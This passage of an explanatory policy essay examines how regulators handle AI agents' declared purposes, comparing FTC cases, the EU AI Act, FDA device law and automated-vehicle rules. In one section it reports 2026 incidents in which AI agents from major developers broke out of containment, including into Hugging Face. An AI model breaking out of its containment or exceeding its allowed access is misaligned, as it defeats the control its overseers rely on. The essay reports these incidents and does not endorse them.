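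The other case concerned a false report to a government agency. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had already hit, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to federal safety regulators left out the dragging, which investigators could prove because the car had recorded video. The company later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

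The FTC has also shown that it doesn't want to punish AI companies merely for what their tools could do. In 2024, it acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed fake product reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set aside the resulting order, saying the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation. An operator that says nothing about a harmful capability probably has less to fear from the FTC than one that falsely denies having it.

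More cases about agents' behaviour may follow. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports in September 2026 that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. California's suit is further along, and it mainly alleges that a company claimed more control over its agents than it had. If the state wins on that point, developers will have a stronger reason to test their containment before describing it.

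### Operators that regulators cannot reach

All these laws work only if there is an identifiable person or company to register, sue or fine. OpenAI is easy to identify, with a headquarters in San Francisco and billions of dollars in revenue. But anyone can download an open-weight model, one that its developer has released for others to run, and set up an agent on rented computers under a false name. A fraudster abroad who does this won't file an honest declaration and probably won't file any. Critics can therefore object that declaration laws burden established companies while missing the operators most likely to cause deliberate harm.

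The FTC has legal authority over foreign deception that foreseeably injures Americans. But its fines can deter a foreign operator only if it can find the operator and collect the money, which may require a foreign court's help.

Defenders can reply that regulators do not need to find an operator if someone else can block its agent. Warner's draft would let a large platform refuse any agent whose provider had not registered. Suppose an anonymous operator expects to make $50,000 by using an agent on a bank's site. If the bank recognises and blocks nine out of ten such agents, the expected gain falls to $5,000. Wikipedia's editors used the same approach when they blocked TomWikiAssist for lacking approval.

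A platform can refuse an unregistered agent only if it recognises it as an agent, which is hard when the agent works in a customer's own browser. Refusing unregistered agents also doesn't stop false registrations. A fraudster could register a shell company and attest to whatever the form requires, then have up to 180 days before an evaluation. Warner's draft also counts people who run agents for themselves as providers, so many hobbyists would have to register, and most might never hear of the rule.

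Lawmakers could make false registrations more expensive by requiring a deposit, as some proposals for blockchain agents do, or an American representative who accepts liability. Either would let a regulator collect a penalty without going to a foreign court. Both would also keep out honest foreign companies and individuals who cannot afford them, so it would make sense to require them only for agents with access to money or sensitive data.

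Another reply is that laws on large developers address a different danger. SB 53 concerns the risk that the most powerful models help cause mass deaths or enormous damage, and few organisations can afford to train them. Some of the most serious known agent incidents of 2026 involved major companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

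That record is incomplete because companies chose what to disclose. KQED points out that Chinese developers and others may have had such incidents without reporting them. Anonymous operators disclose nothing, so they may cause a larger share of the harm than public reports suggest. A declaration law can still be worthwhile for the companies it reaches, but a bank that deals with anonymous agents needs its own payment limits with or without such a law.

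## Product law: rules in which the declared use sets the maker's duties

In several industries, even a true statement of what a product is for has legal consequences, because regulators use it to decide which safety duties the maker has. If two companies sell almost identical software, the one that declares the riskier use may have to do far more testing and paperwork. The European Union regulates AI systems this way, and the United States has long done the same with medical devices. Rules on automated driving also depend heavily on what the carmaker declares.

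Duties that grow with the breadth of the declared use discourage vague declarations, but they also tempt a maker to declare a narrow use and sell the product for a broader one.

Suppose a software company sells the invoice agent and earns €200,000 a year from customers who use it to pay bills. It could earn another €500,000 from customers who want the agent to score freelancers' credit and decide who gets an advance. Meeting the duties that come with that use would cost €300,000 a year.

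| | Sells the agent for paying bills only | Also sells it for scoring freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Declares bill-paying only | €200,000 | €700,000 |
| Declares both uses | −€100,000 | €400,000 |

The company earns most by declaring one use but selling the product for two. Regulators remove this incentive only if the mismatch costs the company more than €300,000 a year on average.

### Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

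The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, although many of its duties apply later. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The duties of providers of "high-risk" systems include managing risks, keeping technical records and making human oversight possible. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services. Safety components of certain regulated products are also high-risk.

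*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements. An authority can therefore compare the sales page with the manual, without having to prove what the company privately wanted.

A provider can also decide for itself that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk. *Article 6* allows this if the system only does a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else makes. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or finances.

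In May 2026, the European Commission published its reading of these rules in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a provider cannot qualify for the exemption simply by requiring a human to be involved. Authorities can re-examine a classification, order corrections and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the duties.

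A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, would have dropped the registration duty. Parliament and the member states' governments kept the duty but simplified the entry, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing. The current list of fields, in *Annex VIII*, still includes the intended purpose and the ground for the exemption. It no longer includes a short summary of the provider's reasons, which was point 7 in the original list, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A journalist or rival company can therefore see that a provider claims its system does a "narrow procedural task" but not why. National authorities can still demand the full assessment.

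### The invoice agent in Europe

Annex III of the AI Act does not list paying suppliers, so the invoice agent is not high-risk. Its provider needs no exemption and does not have to register it. If the declared $500 limit is false, customers have to rely on contract and consumer law, much as they would without the Act.

Scoring freelancers is different, because Annex III includes evaluating people's creditworthiness. In its draft, the European Commission counts sole traders and other self-employed people as natural persons, but makes an exception for systems that use only business data. An agent that judges a freelancer by personal payment history would probably be high-risk. Such scoring would also be profiling, which rules out the exemption.

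The provider might try to avoid this by dividing the work, with one agent sorting the freelancers' records and another scoring them. Sorting documents is a standard example of a narrow procedural task. But the draft guidelines treat linked agents as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. Dividing the work therefore wouldn't help the provider, at least where an authority can find out how the agents are connected.

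Now suppose the provider sells the agent only for bills, and a customer adds the scoring. Under *Article 25*, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must help by supplying technical documents, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these duties and added penalties for neglecting them (official text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

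The original provider has no duty to help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Writing that sentence takes almost no effort, so most providers of ordinary business software have good reason to include it. A customer that makes the system high-risk anyway would then have all of a provider's duties for a system it did not build, without a right under this article to the documents it needs. The customer might drop the new use, which is presumably the intended result, or it might continue without telling anyone.

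### Agents with no particular purpose

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, points out that the purpose of many agents is harder to determine because they can do almost any office task. Before the draft guidelines came out, Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, thought that providers of general-purpose systems could argue that they had not designed their systems for a high-risk use. She said in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it.

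Under the European Commission's stricter draft guidelines, high-risk uses count as part of a system's purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude them. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and notes that many providers advertise uses in recruitment and human resources.

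This is close to Milgrom's "extreme skepticism", because the authority assumes the worst that a sweeping description allows. "Handles any office task" could therefore make the whole system high-risk. But the presumption does not cover every vague phrase. "Assists with accounts payable" would probably stay outside Annex III because it names one ordinary business function, even if a bank learns little from it.

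Lawyers are already advising clients to narrow their wording. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) recommends avoiding language that promotes high-risk uses, unless the provider intends to accept the resulting duties. It adds that foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of a system's purpose. A provider that follows this advice may stop seeking recruiters as customers, which is what the Act is meant to achieve. Or it may keep selling to them and leave them out of its brochures. The sales page and the manual will then agree, and an authority will need other evidence.

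The Commission's reading could still change. Its guidelines do not bind courts, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). A provider could argue in court that the Act defines purpose by what the provider specified, and that a provider who stays silent has specified nothing.

The rules are also still untested in practice. The Omnibus moved the start of the Annex III duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start of the duties for safety components of regulated products to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

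The penalties may also be too small to deter small companies. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. The company in the example saves €300,000 a year by hiding the second use. If its turnover is €2 million, its maximum fine is €60,000. An order to comply or withdraw the product would hurt it more, but the authority can issue one only after it discovers the hidden use.

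The Omnibus also contains a rule that makers cannot avoid by declaring a modest use. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards, systems whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Calling such an app a photo editor does not exempt it. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents that can move money, but they would have to define the forbidden result as precisely, and most payments are harmless.

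### Medical devices: evidence beyond the label

American law treats a product as a medical device only if it is intended for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The same wrist sensor can therefore be a fitness gadget or a regulated device, depending on its intended use. Intended use also determines how closely the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees a device, according to The National Law Review.

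The FDA judges a device's intended use by the company's "objective intent". Under eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the company's expressions, the device's design or the circumstances of its distribution can show that intent. The FDA can therefore examine how a device works and who the company sells it to, even if every document agrees with the label. If the actual intended use differs from the one the FDA approved or cleared, the device can be misbranded, which can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

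In 2016, for example, a jury convicted two executives of Acclarent, a maker of sinus surgery devices, of misdemeanours for distributing misbranded and adulterated devices, but acquitted them of fraud. The FDA had cleared the company's Stratus device for keeping a sinus open, with saline inside. Prosecutors presented evidence that Acclarent had designed it to release a steroid and had trained its sales staff to sell it for that use. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023, rejecting the argument that free speech barred prosecutors from using the executives' promotional statements as evidence of intent.

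A similar inquiry into the invoice agent would examine more than its card. If the login allows payments of $5,000, the software has a payroll menu, and the sales team demonstrates it to payroll managers, the statement "intended for small supplier bills" is hard to believe.

Objective evidence does not always settle whether a product is a medical device. In July 2025, the FDA warned WHOOP, which sells a fitness band, that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. WHOOP called it a wellness feature. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a disclaimer could not change the feature's purpose. In January 2026, new FDA guidance allowed some blood-pressure features as wellness products, which gave more weight to makers' declarations although the technology was the same.

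A declared use constrains users much less than makers. American doctors may legally use an approved drug or device for purposes not on its label, a practice called off-label use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about 21% of American prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that most of those had little or no scientific support.

A company usually knows when health professionals use its product for an unapproved purpose, and earns money from it. Older FDA rules allowed the agency to use such knowledge as evidence of the company's intent. The agency revised its definition of intended use in August 2021, as King & Spalding describes. It can no longer find that a company intends an unapproved use solely because the company knows about it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues that even setting production levels to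 meet off-label demand should not establish intent on its own.

The AI Act and device law therefore differ in how they treat a user who goes beyond the declared purpose. In Europe, the company that turns its invoice agent into a credit scorer takes on a provider's duties. An American surgeon who uses a device off-label does not become its manufacturer, and the surgeon's training, licence and malpractice liability protect patients instead. That protection would be missing if American lawmakers copied device law for AI agents, since anyone can put an agent to a new use.

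### Declared operating conditions for cars

Engineers commonly classify automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5, on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Levels 3 and 4, the system does all the driving under conditions its maker specifies, called the operational design domain. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when asked. At Level 5, the system can drive wherever a human could.

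An operational design domain can be a very exact scope declaration. In 2023, California allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer a Level 3 system on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. The car can check most of those conditions itself and keep the system off when they are not met.

Tesla relied more on its drivers to keep to the declared use. Its manual described Autopilot's steering feature as intended for limited-access highways, which have no crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Federal crash investigators blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for inattention. They also blamed Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. An AI agent's documentation can likewise state a payment limit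 while the payment system accepts any amount.

A carmaker's choice of level also determines many of its duties. California requires a permit to test or deploy vehicles at Level 3 and above, and companies that test them must report collisions and the occasions when a human had to take over. A Level 2 system needs no such permit. Carmakers therefore have a strong reason to declare that a system only assists the driver.

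In December 2016, Uber put self-driving prototypes on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they were not autonomous because an employee sat ready to take over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber later applied for a permit.

Tesla's position was harder to challenge. In late 2020, it told the DMV that its city-driving feature was Level 2 and would remain so in its final release, so the permit rules did not apply. It was selling the feature to the public as part of a package called "Full Self-Driving Capability". In 2022, the DMV accused Tesla of misleading advertising. Tesla argued that it had told drivers to stay attentive, while the DMV argued that such disclaimers contradicted the advertising but did not correct it.

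An administrative judge found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing first. In February 2026, the DMV said that Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it dropped the suspension.

The case took more than three years, and Tesla kept selling the package throughout. Tesla changed its advertising but kept the Level 2 classification, so it did not take on the duties of a company that declares a self-driving car. That is a fair result if the cars need constant supervision, as Tesla told the DMV. A regulator that suspected otherwise would have to test what the system can do.

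Since 2021, federal safety regulators have also required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, not just more automated ones. A carmaker therefore can't avoid all reporting by declaring a lower level of automation, although its exact duties still depend on the level.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, links the declared use, the product's actual abilities and the advertising. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the maker designed a feature to let the vehicle travel without anyone monitoring it, and the vehicle can do so safely and legally. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

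The authorisation identifies each self-driving feature and the locations and circumstances in which it may drive. A feature authorised only for motorways remains unauthorised in a city, even if the owner turns it on there. A named company takes continuing responsibility for whether the vehicle still passes the test, and the person in the driver's seat is generally not guilty of offences arising from how the car drives while the feature is on. Makers therefore have a reason to choose the broader declaration, since only an authorised feature lets their customers legally stop watching the road.

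The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false or misleading information relevant to vehicle safety, or to withhold such information when the law requires it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years for an aggravated offence, when a danger connected with the false or missing information leads to death or serious injury. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, so the standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability. The company must also nominate a person to be responsible for the information, and that person can be prosecuted, so even a company with few assets has reason to take the penalty seriously.

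Two further offences deal with marketing. The government can reserve words for authorised vehicles, and it is an offence to use those words to market any other vehicle. In 2025 the government consulted on a list that included "self-driving" and "driverless". The second offence is marketing a vehicle in a way likely to confuse users about whether it can drive itself safely and legally. A carmaker may still describe its system as driver assistance and avoid authorisation, but then it cannot advertise the car as one that drives itself. California reached a similar result with Tesla only after a long dispute about particular names.

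The government plans to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, so no one can yet say how well the offences will work. Courts may struggle with "likely to confuse", especially when a chief executive makes a prediction on social media but the company's website is carefully worded. Authorisation also depends on the regulator having the staff and data to judge whether a car is safe.

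A comparable law for AI agents might authorise the invoice agent to pay listed suppliers up to $500 each. The maker would commit a crime by hiding a test in which the agent paid more, or by advertising it as able to "run your finances". Approval would cost far too much for most office software. Proving what an agent cannot do would also be difficult, unless the payment system enforced the limit.

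### When the maker can see the actual use

All these rules give authorities something to compare with a narrow declaration, but they leave different gaps.

| Rule | What a narrow declaration avoids | What can override it | What happens when a user goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties | Marketing, instructions and technical documents | The user may take on the provider's duties |
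| US device law | Stricter FDA review, or any review | Statements, design and distribution | Doctors may generally do so |
| California's rules on cars | Permits and test reports | The DMV's own view of the system, and advertising law | The driver remains responsible at Level 2 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Authorisation and continuing responsibility | Tests of capability, and the marketing offences | The authorisation does not cover that use |

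The FDA's reluctance to infer intent from knowledge makes sense for products that leave the maker's hands, because a device company cannot stop a surgeon from using its device for something else. But the provider of an agent often runs it on its own servers, where it can usually see which tools customers connect and what kinds of task they set, and can block a use. If 40% of the invoice agent's runs score freelancers' credit, the provider could readily enforce its "bills only" declaration but is choosing not to.

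Regulators could require such providers to compare a sample of actual use with the declared purpose. If the sample showed a substantial undeclared use, the provider would have to block it or accept the duties that apply to it. The rule would have to require providers to check for undeclared uses, so that they could not avoid their duties by keeping no records. The sample would need privacy safeguards, and sampling would miss agents that customers run on their own machines.

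The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems perform after sale, but a provider that has classified its own system as not high-risk has no such duty. A company that hid its system's use for credit scoring to avoid the high-risk classification would therefore also avoid the monitoring most likely to reveal that use.
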